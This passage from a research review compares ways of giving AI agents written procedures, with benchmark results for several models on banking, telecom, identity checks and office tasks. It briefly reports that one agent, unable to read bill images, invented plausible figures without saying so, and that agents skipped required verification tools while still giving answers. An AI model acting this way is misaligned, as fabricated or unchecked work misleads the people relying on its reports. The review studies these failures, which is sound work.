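Almost all the improvement was in refusing requests that broke the rules. That matters to a bank, but the agent barely improved at serving customers who were entitled to what they asked for. The researchers also left out nine tasks, some of which were impossible because of faults in the simulated bank. Counting all nine as failures lowers the three scores to 65.7%, 80.6% and 86.6%.

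The model scored 88.0% with the compiled instructions written as ordinary prose, slightly more than with the program, so turning the procedure into code was not essential. Adding only the list of lookups to the official text brought the score to 76.8%. The larger gain came from putting each condition together with its check, its evidence and the next step. A company could do this to a manual by hand, but the compiler can't, because it needs conditions that are already machine-readable. It also couldn't supply the knowledge that manuals leave out.

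### Do better models need less structure?

The other five models responded differently. The table shows the share of banking tasks each one passed.

| Model | Official text | Whole program | One part at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.4% | 86.4% | 92.8% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 85.6% | 85.6% | 88.8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 81.6% | 81.6% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.2% | 86.4% | 85.6% |
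| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.6% | 68.8% | 54.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.8% | 75.2% | 48.8% |

The compiled text never did worse than the official text, but showing the program one part at a time clearly hurt the two weakest models. On banking alone, the gain for Qwen3.7-Plus could be chance, but across all seven service desks the model passed 75 tasks only with step-by-step guidance and 31 only with the whole program. DeepSeek passed 58 only with step-by-step guidance and 19 only with the whole program. Qwen2.5-7B, on six desks, passed 59 only with step-by-step guidance and 237 only with the whole program.

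The weak models failed even though they answered almost perfectly when the researchers asked them where they were in the procedure. Left to themselves, they didn't act on that knowledge. GPT-4o-mini often kept running checks after it had already done what the customer wanted. Qwen2.5-7B carried out only 4 of the 39 legitimate banking requests, compared with 18 when it had the whole program.

Only the strong models gained from step-by-step guidance, because a model had to follow the guidance fairly consistently to benefit from it. This counts against the simple claim that better models need less structure, although Qwen3.7-Plus fits the claim in one respect, since it gained nothing from the clearer wording.

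Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUIDE*, found a similar benefit with OpenAI's GPT 5.4. They turned customer service policies into diagrams of connected steps. A second copy of the model followed the conversation, found the first step the agent had not completed, and told the agent what to do next. Each task ran four times, and the researchers counted the tasks that succeeded every time:

| Service desk | Agent alone | Agent with guide |
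|---|---|---|
| Telecom | 19% | 61% |
| Airline | 46% | 62% |
| Retail | 60% | 61% |

The researchers counted 54% of the telecom policy's requirements as dependent on the order of steps, compared with under 5% in the other two policies. Fixing a faulty phone line means diagnosing, instructing and checking in sequence, while most retail conditions can be met in any order. Order dependence probably explains why telecom gained so much more, though it can't explain the airline result.

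The agent also needed outside help to keep track of its place in the procedure. On a smaller set of 40 telecom tasks, it succeeded on every attempt at 25% of them without help and 32.5% with the diagram in its prompt. A separate guide with only the original policy text raised this to 35%, and a guide with the diagram raised it to 67.5%. On 40 retail tasks, putting the diagram in the agent's prompt lowered the score from 57.5% to 35%. So giving a strong model well-written steps may not be enough.

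Neither experiment shows whether the gains will last as models improve. A later model might keep track of its place in a long procedure without help, and the guide would then add overhead with no benefit.

### Right answers without the required checks

Both experiments mainly measured success. *One Step at a Time* (Schabert and Peters, 2026) also tested whether the agent had followed the procedure. Schabert and Peters ran 15,475 trials in 13 kinds of business work, such as classifying dangerous goods and checking the identity of business customers. Four models received the same instructions in two ways. In one, the prompt contained the whole procedure. In the other, a server released one step at a time and waited for the agent to report its result before releasing the next.

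The main results cover 12 of the 13 kinds of work and use three measures. Adherence is the share of trials in which the agent used at least half of the expected tools. Path consistency is the share of those trials that followed the most common sequence of tools. Grounded accuracy is the share of all trials in which the agent met the adherence test and gave the right answer. Each cell gives the result with the whole procedure first, then with single steps.

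| Model | Adherence | Path consistency | Grounded accuracy | Change in all right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B (small) | 76% → 95% | 53% → 58% | 61.0% → 67.5% | +2.3 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% → 97% | 65% → 78% | 78.6% → 79.0% | −2.5 points |
| GLM 5 | 92% → 99% | 70% → 77% | 84.8% → 82.0% | −4.7 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% → 99% | 74% → 79% | 85.5% → 83.8% | −3.8 points |

In the identity checks, the lower accuracy came with more reliable use of the verification tools. With the whole procedure in its prompt, DeepSeek gave the right answer on 73 of 90 business customers, but it had skipped the tools for 36 of those 73. With single steps it was right on only 35, and it had used the tools every time. A company that needed only correct answers would have lost more than half of them, but a bank that must prove it checked each customer would have lost only two usable answers,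 going from 37 to 35.

An agent can pass the lenient adherence test even if it skips almost half of the tools, or calls them and ignores the results. If the test requires the agent to call every expected tool, GLM 5 and Kimi do slightly worse with single steps than without them. That version is too strict for procedures that can properly end early. Since both versions have flaws, the improvement is well established only for the small model.

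Giving agents single steps did the most harm where the procedure branches and the agent has to look ahead. Averaged over the four models, grounded accuracy fell by 21.6 points on video classification and by 14 points on one of two referral fraud detection tasks. It rose by 39.8 points on detecting faked web traffic, where agents had often ignored the procedure in their prompt.

Releasing steps one at a time cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much, because the model rereads the conversation at every step. For Kimi, the cost rose from 2.1 to 4.4 cents per task. At the $90 an hour assumed for permission prompts, the extra 2.3 cents would pay for less than a second of a reviewer's time, so it seldom matters if the record saves anyone from reconstructing what happened. The wait may matter more, since a task took 81 seconds instead of 37.

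### Faults in the procedure itself

An agent that follows every step of a procedure also follows the faulty ones. In pilot runs of a customer service procedure, agents did 14 points worse with single steps. The step records showed that the procedure checked whether to escalate a complaint before checking whether it was already resolved. An AI agent given those records reversed the order in under a minute, which cut the gap to 4 points. Without those records, someone would have had to read through the conversations to find the fault. But the evaluation favours single steps, because Schabert and Peters made such repairs using tasks that they later used for the evaluation, and they had no equivalent records for improving the other version.

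A fourteenth kind of work, warehouse inspection, was excluded because its tool was faulty. The tool decided whether a barcode matched by testing whether the order number was even, and it contradicted the answer key in 62 of 150 cases. The agent that followed fixed steps trusted the tool and scored 45%. The free agent, which had the whole procedure, read the correct value directly from the input and scored 57%. It could work around a problem nobody had foreseen, but its better score also hid the fault.

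### Two experiments that disagree about small models

Guidance harmed the small models in Yu and colleagues' experiment but helped the small model in Schabert and Peters' experiment. Yu and colleagues' agents had to enter and leave nested parts of a program and choose branches, while Schabert and Peters' server gave the agent the next instruction. Ministral 3 is also newer than Qwen2.5 and GPT-4o-mini. Either difference could explain the opposite results, so a model's size is a poor guide to how much structure it needs. Yu and colleagues sensibly advise testing each model before switching on step-by-step guidance.

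Another of their tests suggests a compromise for capable models, which is to show the current part first and the whole program below it. With this layout, DeepSeek passed 91.0% of tasks across the seven desks, compared with 88.2% for the whole program alone and 92.9% for the current part alone. Most of the benefit therefore came from pointing to the current step, and hiding the rest added only 1.9 points. An agent that can see the later steps might avoid some of the losses on branching procedures, though nobody has tested this on Schabert and Peters' tasks.

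Yu and colleagues' software records a skipped check but doesn't block the action that follows. They recommend a hard barrier before irreversible actions, like the one guarded commits provide for payments.

### Giving an agent a person's procedure

A written procedure can also teach an agent a method it wouldn't have chosen. For *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) recorded 48 human workers and four AI agents on 16 office tasks, and used software to turn the recordings into lists of steps. In one task, an agent had to copy figures from pictures of bills into a spreadsheet. It couldn't read them, so it invented plausible numbers without saying so. When the researchers gave it the steps that people had used (open the bills one by one, extract the data from each and combine the results), it got the task right.

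The same help failed on a data analysis task, where the agent could not find the right files in the folders even with a person's list of steps. The list probably added little, since human and agent procedures shared 83% of their steps across the study. When a person collected the files first, the agent finished the analysis correctly, and the work took 68.7% less time than a person needed alone.

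These are single demonstrations with agents from 2025, and newer agents may manage both tasks unaided. The demonstrations still suggest that, before writing more instructions, it is useful to ask whether the agent lacks a method or the ability to carry one out.

### People choose the problem, agents check the proof

VALG, a system for research on the theory of machine learning, gives people the open-ended decisions and leaves the fixed ones to agents. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *VALG*, divide the work into two stages:

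1. Agents survey the literature, choose lines of research, propose ideas and state one precise theorem to prove. After each of these steps, an expert can approve the result, edit it or ask for another attempt.
2. Once the theorem and its assumptions are fixed, agents plan and write the proof. Separate reviewing agents check the plan, each step and the finished text, and send errors back to the smallest part that needs repair.

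The researchers' reason resembles Kaplow's distinction between rules and standards. Judging whether a question is worth studying takes expertise that nobody has reduced to criteria, so that judgment is still left to a standard. A fixed theorem gives reviewers something definite to check. It also stops an agent from quietly proving something easier, because if the theorem can't be proved as stated, the system must open a new version and record how it differs from the original.

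VALG fully solved two of nine problems taken from a 2026 conference's open questions, and partly solved the other seven. This shows that the arrangement can produce results, but not that it is the best division of labour, because the researchers didn't compare it with a version in which people reviewed the proofs. People gave the finished proofs only a rough check, so the study doesn't measure how many errors the reviewing agents miss. The expert's part is optional, since in "autopilot" mode the system approves its own choice of problem by default.

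Medical researchers divide the work differently in RoB 2, a tool for judging the risk of bias in clinical trials. Assessors answer set questions, for example about randomisation and missing data, and fixed logic turns the answers into a proposed rating. A project in Glasgow turned the tool into executable rules and found completed forms with no sound judgement behind them. Software can confirm that every question has an answer and that the rating follows from the answers. But someone who has read the trial and understands the treatment still has to judge whether missing data could have distorted the result.
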